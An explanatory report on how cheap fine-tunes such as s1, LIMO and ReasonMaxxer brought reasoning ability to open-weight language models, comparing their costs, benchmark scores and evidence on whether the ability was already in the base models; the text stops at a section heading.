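# Cheap reasoning elicitation and the spread of frontier reasoning ability

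## Base models, reasoning models and the cheap fine-tunes of 2025

In *s1*, published in early 2025, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned an openly available language model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 worked examples, which took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors (GPUs). They reported that it scored 56.7% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong American secondary-school students, against 44.6% for OpenAI's o1-preview. OpenAI had released o1-preview only the previous September, as an early version of a new kind of model, and had not published its training method.

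The effect of those 26 minutes of training depended on all the model's earlier training, so it helps to know how developers make a language model.

### Pretraining and post-training

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The network's behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which training adjusts. These are billions of numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next.

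Developers first pretrain the network on an enormous body of text. At each position, they adjust the weights so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. The text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its DeepSeek-V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, pretraining takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

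A base model has learned to predict text and has had no further training for a particular purpose. It can continue almost any kind of document, and it picks up a good deal of mathematics because the web pages it learns from include worked solutions and forum answers. But it makes a poor assistant, because when given a question it may well continue with ten more, since a list of questions is also plausible text.

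Post-training is all the training after pretraining. In one part of it, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers token by token. This works much like pretraining, but on far fewer and more carefully chosen texts. Guo and colleagues point out that solutions written by people often leave out the steps where the writer checks or reconsiders the work, so a model trained on them gets little practice at either.

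Muennighoff and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning. Their starting point, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, was not strictly a base model, though they call it one, because the Chinese company Alibaba had already post-trained it to follow instructions (hence "Instruct" in the name). Their 1,000 examples therefore built on another developer's post-training as well as its pretraining.

In reinforcement learning, the other main part of post-training, the model makes its own attempts at a task instead of learning from example answers. Each attempt receives a score, called a reward, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring attempts more probable. For ordinary chat, the reward usually reflects human preferences between answers, often through a second model that predicts those preferences. The reward can be simpler in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare the final answer with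 the known one, or run the submitted code against tests, and return 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a term that Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, traces to the Tülu 3 paper of late 2024. The AIME suits the method because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

In its simplest form, such a reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, regardless of the steps the model writes to reach it.

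### Reasoning traces and why length helps

Developers train a reasoning model to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The text of those steps is called the reasoning trace, or often the "chain of thought". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until it drowns. A model without a trace answers "a sugar cube" and then justifies the answer clue by clue. A model with a trace considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, checks each against the clues, and answers "coffee bean".

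This works partly because the network does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. A model that has to answer at once can do very little computation between reading the question and writing the first word of the answer. A trace of 5,000 tokens gives it 5,000 runs of the network, each able to build on the intermediate results written by earlier runs. The model can also test a result, find that it fails and try a different approach, which it cannot do once it has given its answer.

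Test-time compute is the computation used to run a finished model, and it grows with the length of the trace. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1, shows accuracy on the AIME rising with test-time compute. The plot's compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. A developer can also use the compute for many separate attempts. The full o1 model averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem, 83% with a vote across 64 attempts, and 93% with 1,000 attempts ranked by a learned scoring function.

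The evidence that longer traces by themselves improve accuracy is weaker than these curves suggest. While DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of its R1 model, accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% and the traces grew steadily longer. But training also changed the weights, so the gain could have come from better steps as much as from more of them. Muennighoff and colleagues ran a cleaner test by leaving the trained model unchanged and varying only when it stopped. Whenever the model was about to end its trace, they blocked the ending and inserted the word "Wait". Accuracy rose from 50% to 57%, or two more problems solved on a test of 30. The gains levelled off by the sixth insertion, and too many insertions could send the model into repetitive loops.

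### Distillation and open weights

The 1,000 traces in the s1 training set came from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model that Google offered through an API. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher) is called distillation. It can use ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and differs from other fine-tuning in where its examples come from.

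Distillation is cheap because the teacher's developer has already paid to find out what good traces look like. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a method that needs an existing teacher cannot directly advance the best models, though it can speed up the spread of their abilities. Customers can collect traces even from a teacher they cannot download, if its developer lets them read the traces.

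Fine-tuning a student model changes its weights, so it has to be done by someone who holds them. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and offer access through a website or programming interface, where they can watch for misuse, block accounts or withdraw the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download them, run the model on private hardware and train it further. Most of these releases are not open source in the usual sense, because the training code and data stay private. Developers cannot recall weights that people have already copied, and users can remove safeguards far more easily than they could from a closed model.

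Building a cheap reasoning model like s1 therefore requires a student model with open weights and a teacher model with readable reasoning traces. Both were easy to find by January 2025.

### Counting compute

The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of these operations in the run. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip.

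The s1 fine-tune makes an easy example. An Nvidia H100, the GPU that Muennighoff and colleagues used, can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Sixteen of them running for 26 minutes (1,560 seconds) give a ceiling of

16 × 1,560 × 10^15 ≈ 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP.

The true figure is lower, since chips seldom reach their peak speed in practice.

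For pretraining there is a common rule of thumb: six operations per weight per token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, run the token through the network, and about four more go into working out how to adjust the weights. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, of which about 37 billion take part in processing any one token. With its 14.8 trillion training tokens the rule gives

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

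roughly 130,000 times the ceiling for the s1 run. These are different models, so the ratio is good only as an order of magnitude, but no reasonable correction would close a gap that wide. Neither sum includes what Google spent on training the teacher, or what users spend when they run the finished model.

### From o1 to LIMO

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. It said it had used a large-scale reinforcement-learning algorithm, and that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more test-time compute. It did not publish the details of the algorithm, data, reward design and settings that another team would need to repeat the result. It also showed users a model-written summary instead of the raw reasoning traces. Its stated reasons for withholding the traces included competitive advantage, user experience and keeping the traces in a form it could monitor.

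Then, on 22 January 2025, two Chinese companies posted papers to the same preprint server. DeepSeek described how it had trained R1, a model that roughly matched o1 on reasoning tests, and released the weights along with several smaller models distilled from it. *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao et al., 2025) described the reinforcement learning behind Moonshot AI's reasoning model. The DeepSeek paper drew most of the attention. In the 27 January issue of his newsletter, *Import AI 397*, Clark (2025) thought the most overlooked part of it was the distillation, in which DeepSeek used 800,000 examples from a strong reasoner to turn ordinary open models into reasoning models.

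The number of training examples fell quickly after that. The s1 paper, which used 1,000, came out at the end of January. In the first week of February, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported in *LIMO* that a model trained on 817 examples scored 57.1% on the AIME, and argued that the ability to reason was already latent in the pretrained model. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 399*, called it "surprisingly easy" to make a model that can reason, but noted in the same issue that s1 did not approach the performance of R1 or o1. The startup Prime Intellect had meanwhile used R1 to help build a much larger free, public set of 1.4 million reasoning examples.

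By late 2026, reasoning models are no longer a separate product. Most current language models have gone through some form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as Raschka observes, and many let the user choose how much they reason.

People drew three conclusions from the events of that winter. First, if a short fine-tune or a longer trace can raise a model's ability so cheaply, rules that place duties on developers above a set amount of training compute may no longer cover the models they were meant for. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) raises this possibility about test-time compute in general. Second, keeping reinforcement-learning recipes secret may give companies little protection, since others can publish an equivalent method or train on a strong model's outputs. Third, any lasting limit on what an open-weight model can do may have to be built into the base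 model, since anyone with the weights can cheaply train away whatever the developer added afterwards.

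## What the tens of dollars pay for

All three conclusions depend on reasoning ability having become cheap, but "cheap" can refer to either the marginal cost or the full cost. The marginal cost of a model like s1 is the cost of the final training run for someone who already has the starting model, the training examples and instructions that work. The full cost also includes everything needed before that run could succeed: a pretrained starting model, a teacher, a sorted set of examples, failed runs and the researchers' time. For s1, the marginal cost, which the press reported, is around $20, and the full cost is in the millions.

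### From 59,029 questions to 1,000 examples

Muennighoff and colleagues first collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources. About half came from NuminaMATH, a public collection of mathematics problems from websites. The rest included old AIME papers, science olympiads, law-school admission tests and crosswords. The team added 182 questions from Stanford's qualifying exams for doctoral students in statistics, and 23 brain-teasers like those trading firms use in interviews. They sent every question to Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and saved its reasoning trace and answer.

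Then they cut the pool down in three stages. The quality stage removed failed requests and badly formatted questions, which left 51,581. In the difficulty stage, they had two of Alibaba's Qwen models, a 7-billion-parameter model and the 32-billion-parameter model they were about to train, attempt each question. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the attempts. The team threw out any question that either Qwen model got right, reasoning that it was probably too easy, and 24,496 remained.

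To make the set diverse, Claude sorted the remaining questions by branch of mathematics or science. The team drew a branch at random, then drew a question from it, strongly favoring those on which Gemini had written a long trace. They repeated this until they had 1,000 questions, including 384 they had already accepted from sources they trusted. They did not require correct answers, because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning. Claude later judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 traces correct.

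Training took five passes over the examples and 315 weight updates. The student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, was already instruction-tuned and unusually good at mathematics for its size. Muennighoff and colleagues note that it generally matches or beats Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter version on mathematical tasks.

They tested the result on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, on 500 other competition problems (MATH-500), and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 doctoral-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The scores are percentages.

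| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (starting model) | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1-32B | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1-32B with forced lengthening of the trace | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| o1-preview | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |

Fine-tuning raised the number of AIME problems the model solved from 8 to 15. On GPQA, s1 stayed almost 14 points behind o1-preview, so the headline comparison with OpenAI holds only for mathematics. Even there the margin is uncertain, because the model's download page, which the team publishes under the name simplescaling, lists o1-preview's AIME score as 40.0% instead of 44.6%.

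To measure how much the sorting contributed, the team retrained the same starting model on other selections from the pool. The curated thousand scored 50.0% on the AIME, compared with 36.7% for a thousand questions drawn at random. A thousand spread evenly over the branches, regardless of difficulty, scored 26.7%, the same as the starting model before retraining. The selection made less difference on MATH-500, where the random thousand scored 90.6% and the curated thousand 93.0%, so most of the gain there came from training on Gemini traces, however they were chosen.

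They also trained on the whole pool of 59,000 examples. That run took 394 GPU-hours instead of 7 and scored 53.3% on the AIME, solving one more problem than the run on 1,000 examples. With only 30 problems, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better. The extra 58,000 examples improved the score little or not at all. But the team still had to pay for their traces, because its selection method used the length of each trace in the pool.

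### The rental bill

Sixteen GPUs for 26 minutes make

16 × 26/60 ≈ 6.9 GPU-hours.

The bill is that number times the hourly rent of an H100. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) lists H100s at $1.38 to $12.29 an hour in July 2026, so the s1 run would cost between $10 and $85. Most customers pay nearer the bottom of that range. In mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), completed rentals at specialist GPU clouds cost $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53. At those rates the run costs $19 or $24.

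The run would have cost less a year earlier. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts the October 2025 rate for one-year contracts at $1.70 per GPU-hour, or $12 for the run, though 26 minutes of work wouldn't justify a one-year contract.

The published figures run from $6 to $50. The $6 comes from Tim Kellogg, who summarised the paper on Bluesky and gave the price as a guess, with a question mark. The programmer Simon Willison repeated it on his blog as the cost of the run. It implies 87 cents per GPU-hour, well below the cheapest rate that IntuitionLabs found. *Researchers Created an Open Rival to OpenAI's o1 'Reasoning' Model* (Bailey, 2025) quotes Muennighoff telling TechCrunch that he could rent the compute for about $20, which implies a normal price of $2.88 per GPU-hour.

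The "less than $50" figure is an upper limit. The run would have cost $41 at the $5.97 per GPU-hour that Amazon charges for prepaid blocks of H100s, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). A full hour of 16 GPUs at $3 each would cost $48. Press reports described the money as cloud credits, but there may never have been an invoice. Muennighoff told Mashable that the cost was an estimate based on the running time and the number of GPUs (Mauran, *Researchers created an AI reasoning model on par with OpenAI's o1*). The paper acknowledges the use of Stanford's own cluster for part of the work.

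### The full ledger

The table below prices GPU time at $2 an hour, a rate other developers use in their estimates, and calls to other companies' models at $1 to $5 per million tokens. SemiAnalysis paid an average of about $5 per million tokens in early 2026. The table's figures are rough estimates, except for the GPU-hours of the s1 training runs.

| Item | Who paid | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining Qwen2.5-32B | Alibaba | $2–7 million |
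| Post-training it to follow instructions | Alibaba | up to a few hundred thousand dollars |
| Training the teacher, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | unpublished |
| Generating 59,029 traces | s1 team | $200–1,100 |
| Grading attempts for the difficulty filter | s1 team | $150–800 |
| Final training run | s1 team | $14 |
| Other training runs described in the paper | s1 team | about $830 |
| Ten authors' time | their employers | tens of thousands of dollars |

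The pretraining line is based on Olmo 3 Think, a comparable model that also has 32 billion parameters. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, publishes the data, code and weights of its Olmo models. According to the *Olmo 3 Technical Report Summary*, Olmo 3 Think needed 1,024 H100s for about 56 days. Pretraining took about 47 of those days, or 1.16 million GPU-hours, and cost $2.3 million.

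Alibaba probably spent more. Ai2 says in *OLMo 2 32B*, its announcement of an earlier model, that the model cost a third as much as Qwen2.5-32B. If that earlier model cost about as much to pretrain as Olmo 3, Alibaba spent about $7 million. Ai2 was advertising its own product and the ratio is probably rough, but any reasonable correction would still put the cost in the millions.

Olmo 3's remaining nine days, worth about $440,000, went to post-training, including the reasoning training that s1's starting model lacked. That amount is therefore a rough upper limit for the second line.

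No comparable public figure exists for Google's teacher, but the cost of the traces is easier to estimate. They average about 3,600 tokens, or some 212 million for the whole pool, so every dollar a provider charges per million tokens adds $212. The 1,000 selected examples total only 4.7 million tokens, which cost $5 to $24, about as much as the training run. For the filter, Claude graded some 103,000 attempts, two for each of the 51,581 questions. The estimate in the table assumes 1,500 tokens per attempt.

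The paper's comparisons give a minimum for the compute used to train models other than s1. Training on the full pool took 394 GPU-hours, and training on each of the three alternative sets of 1,000 examples took about 7. Together, these runs used about 60 times the compute of the run that produced s1.

There will have been other training runs, because the settings matter. In one test the team cut every training example off at 4,096 tokens. This truncated 74% of them, so the model was seldom trained on a trace that reached its answer. It scored 30.0% on the AIME instead of 50.0%, and its traces were three times as long. A team that started with that setting would have had to find the fault and pay for another run.

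Large developers face the same problem with far bigger sums. Experiments for the Olmo 3 models used more than four times as many GPU-hours as the final training runs. If Alibaba worked in a similar way, even $7 million understates the cost of developing Qwen2.5.

Which of these costs to count depends on the purpose. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose rules for regulators who want to know what a project used. They would count all of a developer's computing costs, including making datasets, paid queries to outside models and discarded training runs. They would leave out open resources that the developer got free from others, because nobody can reliably trace their cost and, since anyone can download them, they are part of the baseline of what everybody can already do. They would also leave out labour.

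By those rules, s1 cost roughly $1,200 to $2,700, about a hundred times as much as the $14 run and about a thousandth of the cost of pretraining.

For later groups, though, the marginal cost is the right figure. The s1 team published its weights, code and 1,000 examples, so another group can repeat the fine-tune for the price of the GPU time. The price will stay low only while companies like Alibaba keep giving away models that cost them millions.

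### The same questions with a better teacher

Seven days after s1, the team released s1.1. They kept the 1,000 questions, the starting model and the training procedure, but replaced Gemini's traces with traces from DeepSeek-R1. So the GPU bill should have been about the same, and any difference between the two models comes mainly from the change of teacher.

The difference was large on the 2025 AIME, which became available only after s1 launched. On the first of its two 15-problem papers, simplescaling reports that the score rose from 26.7% to 60.0%, or from 4 problems to 9. On both papers together, without forced lengthening, Muennighoff and colleagues found a rise from 26.7% to 50.0%, or from 8 problems to 15. Gains elsewhere were modest: 2.4 points on MATH-500, 4 points on GPQA, and none on the 2024 AIME once both models had their traces lengthened. The AIME papers are small tests, so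 a few lucky problems could account for part of the jump, though the score rose on both papers together as well as on the first alone.

R1 was a stronger teacher than Gemini. It scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, compared with the 60.0% the team measured for Gemini, and Claude judged 63.0% of R1's traces correct, compared with 53.6% of Gemini's. A teacher's general strength does not seem to be enough, however, because the team got a worse student from the traces of Claude 3.7, a later Anthropic model, than from R1's. They did not publish the scores for that comparison.

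Switching from Google's model to DeepSeek's R1 replaces Google's unpublished development costs with DeepSeek's, which were about $294,000 for R1's post-training alone. The s1 team paid almost none of that because DeepSeek had released R1's weights for anyone to use. Under Casper and colleagues' rules, the improvement cost almost nothing.

### What other small efforts cost

s1 came a few weeks after a similar result, although press coverage made it look like a sudden fall in price. In January 2025 the NovaSky team announced Sky-T1, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that it had trained for less than $450 and said was on a par with o1-preview. The team used 17,000 training examples, compared with 1,000 for s1.

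Later the same year, a group at the Chinese social-media company Sina Weibo spent more on a far smaller model, the 1.5-billion-parameter VibeThinker-1.5B (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *Tiny Model, Big Logic*). They started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which Alibaba had pretrained mostly on mathematics. They fine-tuned it on a deliberately varied set of solutions, then applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, concentrating on problems the model solved about half the time. The two stages took about 3,900 GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100, or about $7,800 at $2 an hour.

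By 2026 the cheapest runs cost less than $10. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) gave each model at most 24 hours of reinforcement learning on a single A40, an older GPU, for about $7.20. Their best result came from further training DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already undergone much longer reinforcement learning.

| Model | Parameters | Final training | Cost | AIME 2024 |
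|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1-32B | 32 billion | fine-tuning on 1,000 traces | $14–20 | 56.7% |
| Sky-T1-32B-Preview | 32 billion | fine-tuning on 17,000 traces | under $450 | 43.3% |
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | reinforcement learning | about $4,500 | 43.1% |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 1.5 billion | fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | about $7,800 | 80.3% |
| DeepScaleR with one more day of training | 1.5 billion | reinforcement learning | about $7.20 | 40.0% |

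The costs cover different things, so the table does not show which project was most efficient. VibeThinker's cost excludes producing its training data, most of which came from public datasets. VibeThinker scored slightly higher than R1 in mathematics, but only 46.7% on GPQA, against R1's 71.5%. Xu and colleagues suggest that a small model may have less room for general knowledge.

In the $7.20 result, Khan and colleagues measured DeepScaleR at 28.9% before their training and 40.0% after it, but Xu and colleagues list the model without that training at 43.1%. The difference between the two starting figures probably comes from test conditions. Khan and colleagues capped answers during training at 3,584 tokens, far fewer than usual for DeepScaleR, and they suspect that the model mainly adjusted to the reward and learned to give shorter answers. Much of the gain may therefore reflect ability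 that DeepScaleR already had but could not show under the short cap.

### The same fifty dollars on a weak model

At October's price of $2.74 an hour, the s1 budget of $50 rents an H100 for 18 hours, more than twice the compute of the s1 run. If the final run produced the reasoning ability, spending that budget on a much weaker starting model should improve it about as much as the s1 run improved Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

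Khan and colleagues came close to running this experiment, but with reinforcement learning instead of a teacher's traces. Besides DeepScaleR, they applied the $7.20 training to four models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct stayed at 2.5% and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B at 1.0%. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 3.8% to 4.8%, and Qwen3-0.6B fell from 9.4% to 8.5%. Only DeepScaleR, on which another team had already spent $4,500, clearly improved.

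Khan and colleagues explain this as a cold start: a model that almost never solves a problem gives reinforcement learning nearly nothing to reward.

Some of the evidence is weak. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B improved on the easier MATH-500 during training, but their final scores are within a tenth of a point of their starting scores on all nine contest measures that Khan and colleagues report. That is odd for models whose weights had changed. A mistake in the final test, such as running the models without their new weights, would produce the same pattern. Traces from a strong teacher might have helped where reinforcement learning did not, since a student can copy a solution it could never have found itself.

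More money helps. Xu and colleagues spent about $7,800 on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to raise Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 6.7% to 80.3%, after Khan and colleagues had gained only one point on the same model with $7.20 of reinforcement learning. Fifty dollars was enough for s1 because Alibaba had already spent millions on its base model, which could solve 84% of MATH-500 before the fine-tune.

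## Whether the reasoning was already in the base model

If Alibaba's earlier spending explains why s1 cost so little, the 26-minute fine-tune may have added hardly any ability. Zitong Yang, who co-wrote the s1 paper, argues for a strong version of this view in his Stanford dissertation, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026). He reasons that if 1,000 examples are enough to bring out strong reasoning, the pretrained weights must already have held it. He concludes that post-training cannot bring out an ability the model never acquired in pretraining.

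Training on only 1,000 examples doesn't show that the reasoning was already in the base model. A stronger model, Gemini, wrote those examples, and the student may have learned something new from them.

### Elicitation, teaching and copying

Elicitation brings out an ability that a model's weights already support. For example, a model might solve a problem in one attempt out of a hundred because it usually rushes to an answer, then solve it in sixty out of a hundred after some training. Teaching adds an ability that the weights did not support, as when a model learns through reinforcement learning (RL) to solve problems it could never solve before. Copying a teacher also adds an ability, but the student learns it from a stronger model's worked solutions.

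To tell these apart, researchers sample the untrained model many times. Their usual measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that only elicits ability the model already has will therefore raise pass@1 a great deal and pass@256 very little. If the trained model solves problems that the starting model misses in hundreds of attempts, training has added ability. The training data show whether that ability came from practice on the model's own attempts or from imitating a stronger model.

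With enough attempts, even random typing would produce a correct solution, so the claim that a base model could already solve a problem is meaningful only for a stated number of attempts. Lucky guesses also count as successes when only the final answer is checked. AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would hit the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts on about 64% of the problems. Somebody therefore has to read the solutions to see whether the reasoning is correct.

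The three policy conclusions from early 2025 depend on what the cheap fine-tunes did. If they brought out reasoning ability the base model already had, pretraining largely fixes what a model can do, and anyone who holds the weights can use that ability for the price of a short training run. That favours building limits into the base model, and keeping an RL method secret would protect little. If RL teaches new abilities, the compute and know-how that developers add after pretraining matter too, and a secret method is worth something. If the fine-tuned models copied a teacher model's reasoning, cheap reasoning depends on having a teacher, and a developer can slow its spread by hiding the teacher's reasoning traces.

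### The same 817 examples on two Qwen models

In their LIMO ("less is more") hypothesis, Ye and colleagues propose that a few examples are enough to elicit sophisticated reasoning if pretraining has given the model the relevant knowledge and the examples show it how to use that knowledge at length. On this view, the number of examples needed does not depend on how hard the target problems are.

To test it, they cut a pool of tens of millions of problems down to 817, keeping ones that even strong reasoning models often got wrong. They took solutions from DeepSeek-R1, other models and people, and kept only those with correct answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the same starting model that s1 used, on these examples. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 16.5% to 57.1%, and on MATH-500 from 79.4% to 94.8%. The same model fine-tuned on 100,000 ordinary worked solutions, most of them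 short, fell to 6.5% on the AIME. Fine-tuned on 114,000 R1 traces, it reached 50.2%.

The gains outside the subject or language of the training examples are better evidence for elicitation than the AIME score. All 817 examples were mathematics, and none was in Chinese. Yet the model's score rose from 48.0% to 66.7% on GPQA, which consists of doctoral-level science questions, and from 27.3% to 75.4% on problems from China's 2024 high-school mathematics league. The examples cannot have taught it chemistry or Chinese, so at least that knowledge was already in the base model.

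Ye and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older Alibaba model with the same architecture and number of parameters, on the same 817 examples. It scored 10.0% on the AIME, 47.1 points below LIMO, and 60.4% on MATH-500, 34.4 points below. They attribute the gap to the newer model's better pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code.

This comparison shows that the examples do not carry the ability by themselves. It leaves open how much of the newer model's success was copying, because a student with a better grounding also learns more from a teacher. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports direct evidence of that effect. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had one teacher, Alibaba's 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, answer each prompt twice, once with a reasoning trace and once without, and trained separate students on the two sets. After 300,000 mathematics examples, a student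 with half a billion parameters scored 9.2% on open-ended mathematics if it was trained on traces and 14.5% if it was not. A student with 14 billion parameters scored 81.3% if it was trained on traces and 66.3% if it was not. So this kind of fine-tune needs a strong base model, whether it elicits reasoning the model already had or teaches the model to copy.

### Comparing models token by token

An experiment can rule out copying by not using a teacher. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what RL changes in a model and then make the same change without RL.

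Researchers took four pairs of models, each a Qwen base model and an RL-trained version of it. The base model answered the MATH-500 problems, always choosing its most probable token. At every position, the researchers checked which token the RL-trained model ranked first given the same text. The two models' top choices differed at between 1.0% and 4.1% of positions. In at least 97% of those cases, the RL-trained model's choice was among the base model's five most probable tokens, and its average rank was slightly below second.

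The disagreements clustered where the base model was unsure. Researchers measure this with entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

summed over all possible next tokens, which is near zero when one token is almost certain and grows as the probability spreads out. Entropy was about 8 to 13 times higher at the positions where the models disagreed than elsewhere.

The researchers then had the base model write its answers again, but wherever the RL model would have produced a different token, they inserted that token and let the base model continue. Accuracy matched the RL model's exactly in all four pairs. Inserting random tokens from the base model's top 20 instead gave no better accuracy than the base model alone.

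The test's design almost guaranteed that the result would match the RL model's answer exactly, though Akgül and colleagues take the match as proof that a few token choices cause the whole gain. Both models always took their most probable token. Where they agreed, the text already contained the RL model's token, and where they disagreed, the researchers inserted it. The test does show how few positions need changing.

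Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran a more informative version. They let the base model sample at random wherever the two models agreed on the most likely token, so its output could differ from the RL model's. On 120 AIME problems, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 10.0% in one attempt and its RL-trained version solved 19.3%. With the RL model's token used at about 4% of positions, the base model reached 18.4%, or 90.5% of the gain. Forcing it to begin with "Alright", the RL model's usual opening, was enough on its own to raise its score to 13.2%. Keeping that opening but using the base model's own top token where the models disagreed gave 14.7%, so most of the remaining gain depended on the RL model's particular choices.

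The mixed answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is about 250 borrowed tokens per answer, which is more than "sparse" can suggest. Even if the base model gave each of those tokens a 30% chance, its chance of choosing all 250 unaided would be 0.3^250, which is effectively zero. It might still reach the right answer another way, but only repeated sampling can show that.

### ReasonMaxxer and its cost table

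Akgül and colleagues built a cheap training method, ReasonMaxxer, on these findings. It works as follows.

1. The base model makes 20 attempts at each of 150 problems. The researchers keep 50 problems on which some attempts succeeded and some failed, which gives 1,000 attempts.
2. They mark the tokens where the base model's entropy was high, roughly the top few percent, as decision points.
3. Each attempt gets a weight, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 5 of 20 attempts succeeded, a correct attempt weighs about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6.
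4. Training makes the tokens at decision points more probable in correct attempts and less probable in wrong ones. A second term penalises any drift from the base model's predictions everywhere else.

The training adjusts only a small add-on to the weights, under 1% of the model's size, and passes over the attempts once. It uses no teacher. The researchers also call it free of RL, but ReasonMaxxer is closer to one round of RL on a fixed batch of attempts. It calculates the weight in step 3 with the formula that GRPO, the RL algorithm behind most of their comparison models, uses to score attempts, and its reward is the same check of the final answer.

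The comparison models came from several groups, including Zeng, Huang and colleagues, whose *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) applied one RL recipe to ten base models. The table gives average accuracy in percent over six mathematics tests. For each starting point, it includes the best-scoring RL model.

| Starting model | Before training | Best RL version | Cost of RL | ReasonMaxxer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
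| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.2 | 28.7 | $200 | 28.2 | $4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1 | 48.5 | $6,300 | 47.2 | $5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.9 | 46.1 | $600 | 46.3 | $5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.3 | 43.6 | $103,000 | 44.0 | $25 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 18.9 | 20.0 | $100 | 27.8 | $4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.2 | 40.6 | $4,600 | 47.6 | $4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 31.9 | 35.6 | $2,268 | 40.1 | $4 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.6 | 5.5 | $600 | 8.9 | $8 |

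The ReasonMaxxer costs are measurements, but several of the others are estimates. Akgül and colleagues estimated the $103,000 from a public training script because the developers had not reported how long the run took.

The accuracy figures are more doubtful than the cost figures. Zeng and colleagues measured their own RL-trained Qwen2.5-32B at 82.4% on MATH-500, but Akgül and colleagues measured the same model at 64.2%. For the base model, the two groups reported 68.6% and 54.8% respectively, so ReasonMaxxer's 63.6% is lower than the score Zeng and colleagues got with no training. The groups used different prompts and settings, and base models are sensitive to both. Part of what ReasonMaxxer recovers may be the habit of answering in the expected form. On the harder AIME, its best score in the table is 19.2%, far below the 50% or more that s1 and LIMO reached with a teacher's traces.

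Mistral-7B, a 2023 model from the French company Mistral, scores near the bottom with every method. That fits the idea that there was little to elicit, but the scores in this row may be unreliable. Akgül and colleagues report that the base model scored 7.0% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 19.9% on the much harder MATH-500, which suggests a fault in the prompt or in how answers were extracted. Zeng and colleagues, using the same kind of RL training, saw Mistral-7B rise from 21.2% to 75.0% on GSM8K. On the 2024 AIME, it scored 0.2% over 32 runs. So RL greatly improved Mistral-7B on easy arithmetic, and the two groups agree only that it stayed poor at contest problems.

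### Hundreds of attempts at each problem

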